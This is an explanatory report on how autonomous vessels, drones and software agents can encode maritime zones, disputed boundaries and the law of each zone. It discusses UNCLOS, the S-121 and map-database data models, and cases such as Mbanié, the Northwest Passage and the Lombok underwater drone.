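# Encoding national boundaries and disputed territorial claims in autonomous systems

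## What a national boundary is, and what a machine needs to know about it

A national boundary is the line where one state's legal authority ends. Beyond it, either another state has authority or none does. On land the boundary often follows a river, a ridge or a row of markers. At sea and in the air nothing marks it, and navigators find it by comparing their position with a chart. For most of history, the person making that comparison also knew roughly what the law on the other side required.

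Autonomous systems now do part of this work. These are vehicles and programs that act without a human decision at each step, including uncrewed ships, submarines and aircraft, self-driving road vehicles, and software agents that carry out tasks such as placing orders or filing applications. To act lawfully, such a system needs machine-readable information about whose law applies where it is and what that law requires of this kind of craft doing this kind of work. Encoding boundaries means supplying both. This is fairly simple between neighbours that agree, but hard where states dispute the line, the territory or the rules, and harder still when any of these changes during a journey.

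### Sovereignty and jurisdiction

Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority over a territory, including its territorial sea and the airspace above both. Jurisdiction is a state's legal power to make, apply and enforce law. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, a commentary on an influential summary of US foreign relations law, gives the usual division into three types. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply that law, mainly through courts. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance. Lawyers distinguish the three because different rules govern each.

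The power to make rules reaches furthest. It requires a genuine connection between the state and what it regulates, which can come from nationality or territory, so a state may legislate for its own ships even on the far side of the world. Territory limits enforcement much more. A coast guard ordinarily cannot board a ship in another state's harbour without that state's consent. A ship in foreign waters is therefore subject to at least two bodies of law, and a single country code for each position on the map is not enough. The stored record has to show which states have power there, which of the three powers each one has, and over what subject.

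This scheme is hard to apply to software agents, because they don't have a position as a ship does. Ryngaert asks whether clearing a dollar payment through a bank account in the United States gives that country a genuine territorial connection to the transaction, and regrets that the US summary did not define the test further. An agent that pays a foreign supplier in dollars raises the same question without crossing a border.

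### The zones at sea and in the air

The main source of law on boundaries at sea is the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, and nearly every distance in it starts from the baseline. Its second part, *Territorial Sea and Contiguous Zone*, defines the normal baseline as the low-water line along the coast, as marked on large-scale charts that the coastal state officially recognizes. Where the coast is deeply indented or has a fringe of islands, the state may instead join suitable points with straight lines. Water on the landward side of the baseline is internal water.

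The outer limits are calculated from the state's baseline. A position seaward of the baseline lies in a territorial sea of full width if it is within 12 nautical miles (about 22 km) of the nearest point on the baseline. Because only the nearest point counts, small features can greatly affect the limit. A sandbank that dries at low tide can push the limit outward if it lies within 12 nautical miles of the mainland, but has no territorial sea of its own if it lies wholly beyond that distance. An island that stays above water at high tide has a territorial sea however small it is, and in open water even a tiny island's covers roughly 1,550 square kilometres.

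Santosuosso's *Maritime Zones and Jurisdiction*, a lecture from the UN's law-of-the-sea office, sets out who may do what in each zone. The table lists the main zones, using scientific research as the example activity.

| Zone | Reach from the baseline | What the coastal state has | Foreign scientific research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal waters | Landward side | Full sovereignty | Coastal state decides |
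| Territorial sea | Up to 12 nautical miles (22 km) | Sovereignty, subject to innocent passage | Coastal state decides |
| Contiguous zone | Up to 24 nautical miles (44 km) | Control to prevent or punish breaches of customs, tax, immigration and health law committed in its territory or territorial sea | As in the exclusive economic zone, if the state has proclaimed one |
| Exclusive economic zone (EEZ) | Up to 200 nautical miles (370 km) | Rights over resources; jurisdiction over research, installations and the marine environment | Under the coastal state's jurisdiction |
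| High seas | Beyond all of these | No coastal state has authority | Open to all states |

Innocent passage is a foreign ship's right to cross a territorial sea if it does nothing that harms the coastal state's peace, order or security. The convention lists activities that make passage no longer innocent, including fishing and "research or survey activities". A coastal state has a territorial sea automatically but must proclaim an EEZ. On the high seas, a ship is still under the law of its flag state, the state that registered it. The continental shelf is a zone of seabed only and can extend past 200 nautical miles where the geology allows.

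Under the convention, what a coastal state's patrol may do depends on the subject as much as on the place, so a machine should not be programmed to treat the state's power as fading steadily with distance. In the territorial sea, where the state is sovereign, it should generally not arrest anyone aboard a passing foreign ship for a crime committed on board during the passage, unless an exception applies, such as when the consequences of the crime reach the coast. Much further out, in the EEZ, the state has no sovereignty, but article 73 of the convention (reproduced on the treaty portal InforMEA) allows it to board, inspect and arrest foreign vessels to enforce its fishing laws.

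The rules for airspace are simpler. The United Nations' *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1948), signed in Chicago in 1944, recognizes each state's "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory, which includes its territorial waters. National airspace ends above the outer limit of the territorial sea. Aircraft have freedom of overflight beyond that limit, over the EEZ and the high seas, but no general right of innocent passage within it. A ship 10 nautical miles off a foreign coast may therefore have a right of passage that a drone at the same coordinates does not.

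### Three different disagreements

States can disagree about where a boundary runs, who owns a territory, or what a state may forbid inside a zone that everyone agrees is its own. News reports tend to call all of these border disputes, but a program that stores them under one label will handle at least some of them wrongly.

Canada and the United States disagree about where their boundary runs in the Beaufort Sea, though nobody contests that Alaska is American and Yukon is Canadian. According to High North News' *Canada and the US Move Forward With Negotiations on the Beaufort Sea*, Canada reads an old boundary treaty as fixing the border along the 141st meridian both on land and at sea. The United States reads the treaty as fixing only the land border, and holds that the sea boundary should follow an equidistance line, which is equally far from the two coasts at every point. That line runs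 east of the meridian because the Alaskan coast bulges outward and the Canadian coast curves inward. The magazine Policy Options puts the area between the two lines at 21,197 square kilometres. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint Statement on Creation of Joint Task Force to Negotiate Beaufort Sea* announced in September 2024 that the two governments would negotiate the boundary through a joint task force.

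Gabon and Equatorial Guinea both claimed Mbanié, an island of about 30 hectares, and two smaller islets, Cocotiers and Conga. In *Land and Maritime Delimitation and Sovereignty over Islands (Gabon/Equatorial Guinea)* (2025), the International Court of Justice found by thirteen votes to two that the title to the islands with legal force between the two states is the one Spain held in 1968, which passed to Equatorial Guinea at independence. The two states had not asked the court to draw the boundary, and it did not, so they still have to settle the land and sea lines between themselves.

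The Northwest Passage, the sea route through Canada's Arctic islands, comes closest to a dispute about powers alone. The United States does not contest that the islands are Canadian. *The United States is the Greatest Threat to Canada's Arctic Sovereignty* (Byers, 2026) recounts how an American supertanker, the *Manhattan*, tested the route in 1969 and Canadian icebreakers freed it from the ice more than ten times. Byers, who writes from a Canadian standpoint, takes the escort as a display of Canadian control. In 1970 Canada widened its territorial sea from 3 to 12 nautical miles, which closed the last strip of high seas through the passage, and claimed powers to prevent pollution. Canada regards the waters as internal, so that foreign ships need its permission, while the United States regards the passage as an international strait that foreign ships may use without permission. The dispute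 is therefore also about the legal class of the water, but the practical question is what Canada may require of a ship that passes through.

These cases require different data. For the Beaufort Sea, a database needs two boundary lines. For Mbanié, before the judgment, it needed one coastline with two possible owners, and every zone around the island depended on which owner the user selected. For the Northwest Passage, it needs one coastline, one owner and two sets of rules.

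### Title, claim, recognition and control

Legal title is the right to a territory under international law. Rodriguez (2025), in *The Notion of Title*, explains that the International Court of Justice uses the word for both the source of the right and the evidence that proves it. Equatorial Guinea had argued for this broad reading in its dispute with Gabon over islands. Gabon at first wanted only documents to count, and it relied heavily on the Bata Convention of 1974. Philippe Sands, a lawyer for Equatorial Guinea, called the document "a photocopy of a photocopy" (DW, *ICJ backs Equatorial Guinea in Gabon islands dispute*), and the court held that it was not a treaty with the force of law.

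A claim is a state's assertion that an area, or a right within it, belongs to it, whether or not others accept this. Recognition is that acceptance, and a state can give it unintentionally by staying silent. The court noted that Gabon had not protested when Equatorial Guinea exercised authority over the islands after independence, and Rodriguez places this in a line of cases in which long silence counted against a state. States and international bodies have therefore learned to be careful. Santosuosso's lecture on the zones, for example, opens with a disclaimer that nothing in it expresses a UN opinion on the status of any territory or boundary.

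De facto control is physical control, regardless of who has the legal right. EJIL: Talk!'s *A Commentary on the Land and Maritime Delimitation and Sovereignty over Islands* recounts that Gabonese forces occupied Mbanié in August 1972, for what Gabon said were security reasons. The court found that title had already passed to Equatorial Guinea by then, so Gabon controlled an island to which Equatorial Guinea held title. The judgment settled the title but did not by itself change who occupied the island. In July 2026 the two governments signed an agreement on how to carry out the judgment. The agreement does not reopen the question of sovereignty, though allAfrica's *Le Gabon et la Guinée équatoriale signent un accord sur un contentieux* (2026) reports the view in Gabon's capital that the country gives up none of its rights. Talks were continuing in early December, according to The Rio Times'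 *Gabon, Equatorial Guinea Islet Talks Go On* (2026).

An operator has reason to care about all four. A patrol boat's crew will enforce the law of the state in control, but a court hearing the case years later may ask which state had title.

### Why a captain's discretion cannot be assumed

Human captains handle much of this by judgement. If a coast guard radios an order in waters where the captain's own government denies its authority, no rulebook fully covers the situation. The captain may slow down, call the owner, comply under protest and log it all. The designers of an uncrewed vessel must specify such responses in advance or leave them to onboard software or a remote operator, who may be out of contact.

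The law also assumes that a person is in charge of the vessel. *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* (Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues, 2025), a study from the US Naval Postgraduate School, points to the international collision regulations, in which rule 2 addresses the responsibility of the owner, master and crew, and rule 5 requires a look-out "by sight and hearing". Some rules call for departures that depend on the circumstances and the captain's experience. Technology may fill part of the gap, since crews already "see" by radar, and manufacturers argue that their systems lower the risk of accidents. But Fletcher and colleagues found no clear statement in international law that a remote operator counts as the ship's master, and they expect courts to hold uncrewed vessels to the human standard. A good AI model might well choose as sensibly as a captain would, but it would still be legally unclear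 whose decision that was. What an uncrewed craft may do in each zone is also partly in dispute.

Boundaries pose different problems for different machines. An uncrewed aircraft needs special authorization from each state it flies over, so a position error can immediately put it in breach. A road vehicle usually crosses a boundary at a known point, where the traffic code changes. For a software agent, the hard part is noticing that another state's law applies.

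### The running example

In a hypothetical case, an uncrewed survey vessel must travel from P to Q. The direct route is 100 km long, and 40 km of it runs through water that states A and B both claim and B patrols. A detour outside both claims is 180 km, which is 80 km longer than the direct route. A requires a permit for survey work, and B requires every vessel to report to its coast guard.

A and B both claim the area, title is unsettled, and B has de facto control. On paper, the vessel could meet both demands by holding A's permit and reporting to B. But either state might object to a vessel that treats its rival as the authority there, and A's permit is of little use if B's coast guard stops the vessel.

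Several steps lie between A's permit law and the movement of the vessel's rudder. Lawyers first establish what the treaties, statutes and official charts provide. Data specialists then turn the limits into coordinates and attach the legal content. *Development of S-121 for Maritime Limits and Boundaries* (Beaupré, Lévesque and colleagues, 2022) describes a data standard in which a record can link the geometry to the rights and duties, the parties, the legal source and the dates. Programmers write the legal conditions, such as the need for A's permit to do survey work in A's zone, into a rule base that the system consults. During the voyage, the navigation system estimates the vessel's position, and the software looks up which zones and claims cover that position and the route ahead. Where claims overlap, a choice rule determines whose rules the vessel acts on. The planner then compares the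 100 km route with the 180 km one. It treats each applicable rule either as a hard constraint, which it may never break, or as a rule it may break if the gain to the task exceeds a set penalty. If the law, the data or the position estimate changes on the way, the software must repeat the steps that depend on it. Finally, the autopilot converts the chosen route into a heading and a speed, and those into a rudder angle and engine power.

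## Storing boundaries and rival claims as data

Before the survey vessel's planner can compare the 100 km route with the 180 km one, the onboard computer needs A's and B's claims in a form it can search. Developers have two main options. One is S-121, a format for official maritime limits from the International Hydrographic Organization (IHO), an intergovernmental body that sets standards for nautical charts. S-121 can carry much of the legal content a vessel needs, but it is still being tested. The other is a general map database such as OpenStreetMap, Overture or HERE. These databases are in everyday use and often hold several versions of a border where states disagree, but they contain very little legal information.

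### What an S-121 record contains

The law of the sea convention requires coastal states to publish their limits as charts or lists of coordinates and to deposit a copy with the United Nations. Beaupré and colleagues say the UN's law-of-the-sea office approached the IHO in 2007 for a technical standard for these deposits. An older chart format, S-57, could show some of the zones, but it was made for navigation and could not express complicated legal situations. In comments on a draft of the resulting standard, S-121, the IHO secretariat described the standard's main purpose as the deposit of national boundary claims and asked the drafters not to list other uses in the introduction. Those other uses would include guiding an uncrewed ship.

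The format has four types of feature:

- A location is a point, such as a turning point that a treaty lists.
- A limit is a line that runs through locations, such as the outer edge of a territorial sea.
- A zone is an area that limits enclose, such as an EEZ.
- A space is a volume, which a data specialist makes by giving a zone a vertical range.

A draft of the specification (IHO, 2016) has codes for airspace, water surface, water column, seabed and subsoil, so a database can return different answers for a ship and a drone above it.

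The draft also separates a limit, which concerns one state, from a boundary, which two states share under a treaty or other agreement. In the running example, the edge of A's claim is only a limit because B has not agreed to it. Another code gives the origin of each point. Some points come directly from a legal document, while software calculates others or adds them so that a long line displays correctly. A point's origin can matter in a legal dispute because the added points never appeared in the treaty.

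Geometry is one of four components of a record. A legal component describes the rights and duties that apply in the area, a party component names the states or organizations involved and their roles, and a source component cites the treaty, statute or official chart that supports each of the others. For A's zone, the four components would be the outline, the permit requirement, state A and A's survey law. Only the geometry is mandatory, so a record may contain an outline but no law.

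In the 2016 draft, rights and duties attach to zones and spaces, never to points or lines. The draft stores each right or duty as a separate object, and many zones can refer to the same object. If a state changes a fishing restriction that covers a hundred zones, a data specialist has to edit it only once.

The draft's lists of legal types are short. Rights can be sovereign rights or rights of access, harvest or easement (for example, to lay a cable). Restrictions can concern time, passage, access, use, jurisdiction or resources. The only specific type of responsibility is maintenance of a facility, and everything else is "other". A's permit requirement would fit reasonably well as a restriction on use. B's duty to report would have to go under "other responsibility", so a program that reads only the code could detect the duty but not identify it. The drafters acknowledged that the lists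 were generic and needed more work.

### Dates, and the debt to land registries

Every S-121 object can have its own begin and end dates, whereas a new edition of a nautical chart replaces the whole chart or data set. The drafters wanted finer control because the rights in a fishing zone may change while its outline stays the same. The dates also let an operator work out which limits and duties applied on the day of a voyage, which could be useful evidence if a state later objects to the voyage.

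Choosing the right date for a boundary change takes legal knowledge. In May 2023, France and the Kingdom of the Netherlands signed a treaty that settles their border in Oyster Pond, a bay on the Caribbean island of Saint Martin. According to OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Disputed territories*, the French Senate approved the treaty in April 2026, but both countries still had approvals outstanding and it was not yet in force. A database that used the date of signature would have moved the border years too early.

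S-121 takes most of this structure from the Land Administration Domain Model (ISO 19152), an international standard for land registries. In that model, a party holds a right over a piece of land based on a document. For example, the party might be a farmer whose right is ownership and whose document is a deed. In S-121, the party is usually a state, the right may be a sovereign right over resources, and the document may be a treaty. S-121 leaves out the parts of the model that don't apply at sea, such as mortgages.

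S-121 keeps records in the way a land registry does, but it has no means of settling rival entries. A land registry normally operates under a legal system whose courts can decide which of two rival entries stands. When two states register claims to the same water, no court or tribunal has that authority unless they agree to go to one or have already accepted its jurisdiction.

The format also allows a location, limit or zone to be recorded only as text. A treaty may describe a limit as 12 nautical miles seaward of the baseline and give no coordinates for it. States may also avoid coordinates because publishing them could prejudice a position on which they have not agreed. A navigation program can't test a vessel's position against text alone, so someone has to calculate a line from the text, or the software has to treat the position of the limit as unknown. Where a record has both text and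 geometry, the draft allows users to treat the geometry as an approximation.

### A separate record for each state's view

The 2016 draft of S-121 states that the standard "does not seek to resolve disputes between States" and that each party can publish its own position. A and B would each issue a data set showing the contested water as that state sees it. Each data set would then be a perspective, meaning one state's version of the map, stored so that users can select it separately.

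The Disputed Area feature type can represent any type of zone, but a state that considers its title beyond question has little reason to mark its own waters as disputed. A vessel's software therefore shouldn't rely on this marker. If both states have published data sets, the software can load them and calculate where the two zones overlap.

This arrangement works better for rival claimants than for states that object to a claim without making one. Ecuador draws straight baselines along its mainland coast, which push its maritime zones outward. According to the OpenStreetMap wiki, Spain, Sweden and the United States dispute these baselines, arguing that the coast lacks the deep indentations the convention requires. None of the three claims the water off Ecuador, so none has its own limit there to publish. A collection of national data sets could therefore show Ecuador's limits without showing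 the objections to them.

S-121 is also not yet an operational product. *Announcement of Publication of the First Edition of S-121* (Sinapi, 2019), a letter from the chair of the responsible IHO committee, presented edition 1.0.0 for initial implementation, testing, evaluation and further review. In May 2026, *IHO S-121 Product Specification* (Baek, 2026) still described that edition as adopted for implementation and testing only. Edition 2.0.0, which was still being planned, would align S-121 with edition 5.2.1 of S-100, the IHO's general framework for marine data. Edition 1.0.0 follows S-100 edition 4.0.0.

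Other parts of S-100 have moved faster than S-121. Marine Technology News' *IHO Member States Adopt S-100 Operational Standards* lists five products approved for operational use in December 2024, covering electronic charts, seabed depth, water levels, surface currents and clearance under the keel. S-121 is not among them. A developer building an autonomous ship can therefore get a standard operational format for water depth sooner than one for maritime boundaries.

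In tests so far, the design has worked better than the tools. Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom sponsored a pilot project run by the Open Geospatial Consortium, a standards body for map data. Beaupré and colleagues report that the data model coped with both the convention's zones and the rights structure from ISO 19152, and that the testers could regenerate official texts from the data. General web mapping tools handled the basic features well but had trouble with relationships between features and with complex attributes, which link an outline to its legal basis.

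### How general maps handle disputed borders

OpenStreetMap is a world map database that volunteers build and anyone may use. The OpenStreetMap Foundation explains its policy on disputes in *Information for officials and diplomats of countries and entities with disputed territories* (2013). The project records what people find on the ground. For national borders, contributors choose one main set of lines that is the most widely recognized internationally and best matches realities on the ground, generally meaning physical control. The foundation adds that including a line in the database does not make it legally correct anywhere, and that map makers may substitute another.

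Volunteers have added tags, which are labels attached to a line or area, to record what the single set of borders leaves out. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Key:claimed_by* explains the main ones. The tag `claimed_by` lists the parties that claim a version of a boundary, `disputed_by` lists those that dispute it, and `recognised_by` lists others that accept it. Several proposals also include `controlled_by`, which records who holds an area. The community rejected the formal proposal that included `claimed_by`, but mappers still use the tag on a number of borders. Off Ecuador, the national limit has `claimed_by=EC` and `disputed_by=ES;SE;US`. An alternative line, calculated without the contested baselines, has these values swapped. The tags therefore record an objection that separate national data sets could miss.

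Practice is less uniform than the policy. In the Ems estuary, the database holds both the German and the Dutch version of the border, so the two countries overlap. The foundation also decided to show Crimea as part of both Ukraine and Russia. Both countries claim the peninsula. The UN General Assembly affirmed that it is part of Ukraine, but Russia has controlled it since 2014.

The rule of mapping what is on the ground is also hard to apply at sea. On land, a mapper can look for a fence or a checkpoint, but patrols at sea come and go, and a stretch of water may have none for weeks. Canada and the United States disagree about the sea boundary at Dixon Entrance, on the Pacific coast, and the database shows both claims there because mapping control at sea is, according to the wiki, "tricky at best".

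Overture is an open map dataset that builds the choice of view into its structure. Overture Maps' *Division*, the documentation for countries, provinces, towns and similar units, describes a property called `perspectives`. It can take two forms. `accepted_by` lists the countries whose maps would include this version of the unit, and `disputed_by` lists those whose maps would leave it out. A record without the property has no known dispute. To draw the map from one country's perspective, a developer follows three steps:

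1. Gather every record that has no `perspectives` property.
2. Add every record that the chosen country explicitly accepts.
3. Add every record that the chosen country does not explicitly dispute.

The same procedure applies to border lines. Overture Maps' *DivisionBoundary* adds a flag called `is_disputed`. When the flag is true, the line is actually disputed if the record lists the parties to the dispute; otherwise, it is a best guess at an unclear border. A program that treated every true flag as a political dispute would record disputes that don't exist.

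HERE, a commercial mapping company, lets customers select a political view. Its *Geopolitical views* uses the Southern Patagonian Ice Field, part of which Chile and Argentina dispute, as an example. The data contain a rectangle around the contested area and a border line running through it. The default international view shows the rectangle with a dashed edge and hides the line. Argentina's view hides the rectangle and shows the line as an ordinary national border. Each feature has a general attribute, and some have a second attribute for Argentina that overrides it.

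### The running example as records

Three records are enough to describe the contested water between P and Q. Each record would contain the type of zone, a start date, and the outline of the area as a list of coordinates.

| Record | Area | Party | Content | Source | Disputed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zone that A claims | A | Survey work needs A's permit | A's survey law | B |
| 2 | Zone that B claims | B | Every vessel must report to B's coast guard | B's reporting rules | A |
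| 3 | Water that B patrols | B | De facto control | Dated reports of patrols | – |

Records 1 and 2 fit the S-121 pattern, but Record 3 does not because the 2016 draft has no feature type for actual control. An operator would have to add its own layer for control and keep the evidence for it, since control is a matter of fact that no statute can establish.

Suppose the software now queries a point halfway along the 40 km contested stretch.

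| Query | State returned | Demand returned | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's perspective | A | Permit for survey work | B's reporting duty and B's patrols |
| B's perspective | B | Report to B's coast guard | A's permit requirement |
| De facto control | B | None, unless the software goes on to record 2 | A's claim and its permit requirement |
| All records | A and B, with B in control | Permit and report | Which state's rules to act on |

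Each of these answers is correct. The query under A's perspective returns A's position, which may be all that a map for schools in A needs. But a vessel that loaded only this view would arrive with a permit, fail to report, and unexpectedly meet a patrol boat. Only the query across all records shows that there is a dispute, and the choice rule is still needed to determine which state's rules to act on.

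The example also shows that Overture's procedure depends on complete data entry. If record 1 lists B as disputing it and record 2 lists A, the steps produce a clean map for each claimant. But if the developer writes only that A accepts record 1 and B accepts record 2, a literal reading of step 3 puts record 2 on A's map as well, because A has not explicitly disputed it. Someone has to enter A's objection, even though it is obvious, or write software that infers it.

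### What a map view cannot tell a vessel

A political view specifies what a map should show a particular user, and HERE advises customers to choose one according to the country of their audience. Determining what an autonomous vessel may do requires different inputs. The law that applies to the vessel depends on its flag, type, activity and position, none of which changes when an operator switches views.

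Selecting a view also removes information. The Argentine view hides the rectangle around the ice field, which gives readers in Argentina the map their country expects. But the rectangle may be the most useful object in the file for a machine planning a route, because it shows where a second state may try to enforce its rules.

Views of this kind also attach to shapes, while some disputes are about rules. For example, changing a line's ownership or position can't express the disagreement over the Northwest Passage. Overture has a property for local norms and rules, but only the kind that help with making and using maps. S-121 could record Canada's requirement as a restriction on passage, but the American objection would need a record from a state with no zone there, the same difficulty as off Ecuador.

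A perspective also depends on each state having one clear view. Peru's constitution claims a maritime domain of 200 nautical miles. The traditional reading treats all of it as territorial sea, which the United States rejects. Peru has not joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but it told the International Court of Justice that it uses the term "maritime domain" consistently with the convention's zones. The OpenStreetMap wiki describes Peru's position as unclear, and the database follows the traditional reading. Whether a foreign drone 100 nautical miles off the coast needs Peru's permission depends on which reading is right, and selecting "Peru's view" does not settle that.

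Even a line from an official source may be unsuitable for the purpose. The IHO's draft warns that features on a navigational product may be deliberately adjusted to emphasize safety, so the limits it shows are not legally definitive. The same limit can mean one thing to a navigator, another under the convention and a third under national rules on marine property, so a developer who copies the line also has to record its context.

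### Gaps, overlaps and defaults

Many programs assume that every point on land belongs to exactly one country. Rival views break this assumption. In the Ems estuary, a lookup across both versions finds two countries, and a program that expects one may keep whichever it reads first. A neutral user has the same problem in the running example. If a third state, C, has taken no position, Overture's procedure puts both A's zone and B's zone on C's map, since C disputes neither. This map accurately shows C's neutrality, but software that needs a single owner will fail on it.

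Areas that no state claims are rarer than areas with rival claims, and easier to overlook. Egypt and Sudan both claim the Halaib Triangle, but neither claims neighbouring Bir Tawil, because the boundary each country prefers puts the triangle on its own side and Bir Tawil on the other's. A program that looks up which state claims Bir Tawil will find none. Some law still applies there, since states can make rules for their own nationals and aircraft.

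A claim may also lack a defined border. Russia claimed four more Ukrainian regions in 2022, and Ukraine rejects the claim. According to the OpenStreetMap wiki, nobody has defined the border of the area Russia claims. A map database then has no polygon to store, and an empty search result could mean that there is no claim, that the claim has no defined border, or that no one has entered the data. Software needs a separate value for each of these three cases.

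When a user doesn't choose a view of a disputed boundary, the supplier's default applies. HERE's default is its international view, and the company warns that some display software cannot switch views. A program that ignores the country-specific attributes will receive the default without warning. Overture stores a default parent for each unit below the level of a country. According to its documentation, this parent is "chosen somewhat arbitrarily" if there is no default political perspective. Another field lists all the possible parents, but a developer in a hurry will probably read the simpler one. This may be harmless on a tourist map, but an arbitrary entry in a supplier's database could determine whose permit a vessel's operator applies for.

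### Laws on how maps show borders

Some states regulate how maps depict their borders. The OpenStreetMap Foundation notes that legal and cultural requirements for the same feature can conflict between jurisdictions, and HERE offers its views partly to help customers comply with applicable law. It gives Kashmir as an example: maps in India are expected to show the region as part of India, and maps in Pakistan as part of Pakistan, while international maps show disputed borders.

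An operator with control rooms in both A and B may therefore need two different screens for the same voyage. This works as long as the screens and the planner don't share one filtered database. If A's law requires maps to show the contested water as undisputed, and the operator complies by deleting B's zone from the shared data, the planner will send the vessel past B's coast guard without reporting to it. The safer design keeps every record in the planning database and applies the political view only when drawing the map. This may not be enough in some countries, because a law might cover stored or distributed data as well as the displayed map. Operators need legal advice on this before they load the data.

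### Missing legal sources

Coordinates usually restate a legal text, and the text can prevail over them. The United States published its maritime limits in the Federal Register (2023) to six decimal places, but some of the coordinates come from treaties that used a different reference system for positions. Under the notice, the treaties take precedence if there is a discrepancy. A vessel that stores the coordinates without a link to the treaty cannot check them against the text that prevails.

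Some older treaties and statutes do not specify what kind of line joins their points, as Bloor (2019) pointed out in *S-121 comments and editorial observations*, a review of a draft of edition 1.0.0 for the UK Hydrographic Office. A line might follow the shortest path over the Earth's surface or keep a constant compass bearing. For two points 100 km apart on the same parallel at 60 degrees north, these lines differ by up to about 340 metres. A data specialist can infer the intended line from the negotiating papers, but Bloor notes that this does not make it certain. The record should therefore show that someone chose the line type.

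Bloor also expected that some states would leave fields empty, and that some would publish features with only minimal information. For data sets compiled by someone other than the state, the comments proposed allowing "unknown" as a value for legal status, since a country's mapping agency and its legislature do not always communicate well. This value is important for autonomous systems because a program may interpret a blank field as the absence of any rule, whereas a person would probably ask someone. If A published the outline of its zone but left out the survey law, the vessel's software should treat the permit requirement as unknown and refer the question to the operator before departure.

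## What the law requires of uncrewed vehicles in each zone

Once a data specialist has stored the outline of A's zone, a lawyer has to establish what the law there requires of the vessel. Most of the answers are settled for crewed merchant ships, but many are not for uncrewed craft, even where nobody disputes the boundaries. States disagree about whether an uncrewed craft is a ship, what it may measure and how a patrol may stop it. The rule base therefore also has to record who owns the craft and what its instruments are doing.

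### Whether an uncrewed craft is a ship

The law of the sea convention gives ships rights of passage but never defines "ship", which it uses interchangeably with "vessel". Fletcher and colleagues compared the definitions in other laws. The international collision regulations cover any watercraft that people use, or could use, for transport on water. A Canadian statute covers any craft capable of marine navigation, whether or not it can propel itself. A small drone that carries only its own sensors plainly navigates, but it is arguable whether it transports anything, so it could be a ship under the Canadian statute but not under the collision regulations.

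Fletcher and colleagues studied five allies that already use uncrewed craft and found that all five treat them as ships in at least some situations. The United Kingdom registered 23 of them in 2021. New Zealand also allows registration, and owners can apply for exemptions from crewing and watchkeeping rules that their craft cannot meet. In a 2002 case about an uncrewed submersible, a Canadian federal court held that a craft can be a vessel with no crew on board. Under the US Navy's 2022 legal handbook, uncrewed systems can operate independently as ships and make any lawful use of the sea. But Fletcher and colleagues found too little agreement worldwide for a rule of customary law, which would bind states through their general practice. A developer should therefore store ship status separately for each state, as with rival boundaries.

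Classifying an uncrewed vehicle as a ship also brings duties. The convention requires states to make the masters of their ships help people in distress at sea. The United States holds that this duty applies to uncrewed ships, while other states argue that a craft with nobody aboard cannot help and is therefore exempt. Under a British industry code, operators should do their best to inform the rescue authorities. A vessel that relies on rights of passage should at least have a rule for reporting a distress call.

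### The object found off Lombok

On 6 April 2026, Indonesian fishers found a torpedo-shaped object in the sea north of Gili Trawangan, an island off Lombok. It was marked with Chinese characters and the logo of a Chinese state shipbuilder, and it carried sonar and an instrument that measures currents at different depths. In *Indonesia Discovered a Subsea Spy Drone. Is it Legally a Ship?*, Liliansa (2026) analyzed what Indonesia could lawfully do with it. The analysis is useful to a programmer because the answer to each legal question changes which question comes next.

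Liliansa first asks whether the object was a ship. The rules on innocent passage assume a vessel that travels on the surface, shows its flag, follows the collision regulations and can communicate with the authorities. The object probably met none of these conditions. However, the convention's rule on surfacing refers to "submarines and other underwater vehicles", which suggests that its drafters thought some underwater vehicles could have the right of passage. If Indonesia decided that the object was not a ship, it would also disagree with the major powers that class such craft as ships.

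If it was a ship, the rules depended on which right of passage it was using. Indonesia is an archipelagic state, and the convention gives foreign ships a special right to pass through the normal international routes between its islands, including one through the Lombok Strait. Ships on these routes may travel in their "normal mode", which the United States and others take to include submarines travelling underwater. Being submerged could therefore have been lawful on such a route but a breach a short distance outside it. The exact position of the find and the direction of travel were unknown.

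Neither regime allows research or survey work without Indonesia's permission, so the object's activity matters under both. Its instruments suggested survey work, but nobody had established what it was doing when the fishers found it.

Finally, warships and government ships on non-commercial service are immune from seizure by other states. Liliansa thinks an uncrewed craft probably cannot be a warship, because the convention's definition requires a commissioned officer in command and a military crew. It could still be a government ship. The shipbuilder's logo suggests a commercial owner, but the company is state-owned, and data on currents can serve science, business or a navy.

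| If the object was | Indonesia's options, following Liliansa |
|---|---|
| Not a ship | Intercept and confiscate it |
| A ship without immunity, claiming innocent passage while surveying | Take the steps needed to stop it, including removing it |
| A ship without immunity, surveying in an archipelagic sea lane | Unclear: the survey is prohibited, but the convention does not expressly allow enforcement |
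| A government ship on non-commercial service | Demand that it leave, or return it, and hold the flag state responsible for any damage |

The investigation was still open when Liliansa wrote in April. Nobody disputes that the waters around Gili Trawangan are Indonesian, so even a perfect boundary database would not have settled any of the four rows of the table.

### The glider that China took in 2016

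In December 2016, a Chinese navy ship took a US Navy glider from the South China Sea, about 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines. A glider is a slow underwater robot that moves by changing its buoyancy and comes to the surface to send data. The *Bowditch*, an American survey ship with a civilian crew, was nearby and about to recover the glider.

The US Department of Defense called the glider a sovereign immune vessel and demanded its return. China's defence ministry said its sailors had found an unidentified device and picked it up to protect passing ships. The ministry also objected to American military surveys in what it called waters facing China. China returned the glider within a week, so no court ruled on the case. The return does not show that China accepted the American view of the glider's status.

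If the glider was a government ship on non-commercial service, it was immune from seizure. If it was only equipment, it still belonged to the US government, and the ship that had launched it was in sight, so China would have needed a legal ground for taking it. China cited the safety of navigation. The glider was in the EEZ that the Philippines claims, but neither the US nor China relied on Philippine law in its explanation.

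Both cases suggest that, even while the law is unsettled, operators can make a craft harder to describe as unidentified by marking it with its flag, a registration number and a contact address. A patrol may still take the craft, but it can see from the markings which government to contact.

### Notice and permission for warships

The convention does not specify whether a warship must ask for permission or give notice before entering a foreign territorial sea. China's 1992 territorial sea law requires government approval for foreign ships used for military purposes. India's 1976 law requires prior notice from foreign warships, including "submarines and other underwater vehicles." The United States rejects both requirements. In 1989, it issued a joint interpretation with the Soviet Union that all warships, whatever their weapons or propulsion, have the right of innocent passage without notice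 or approval.

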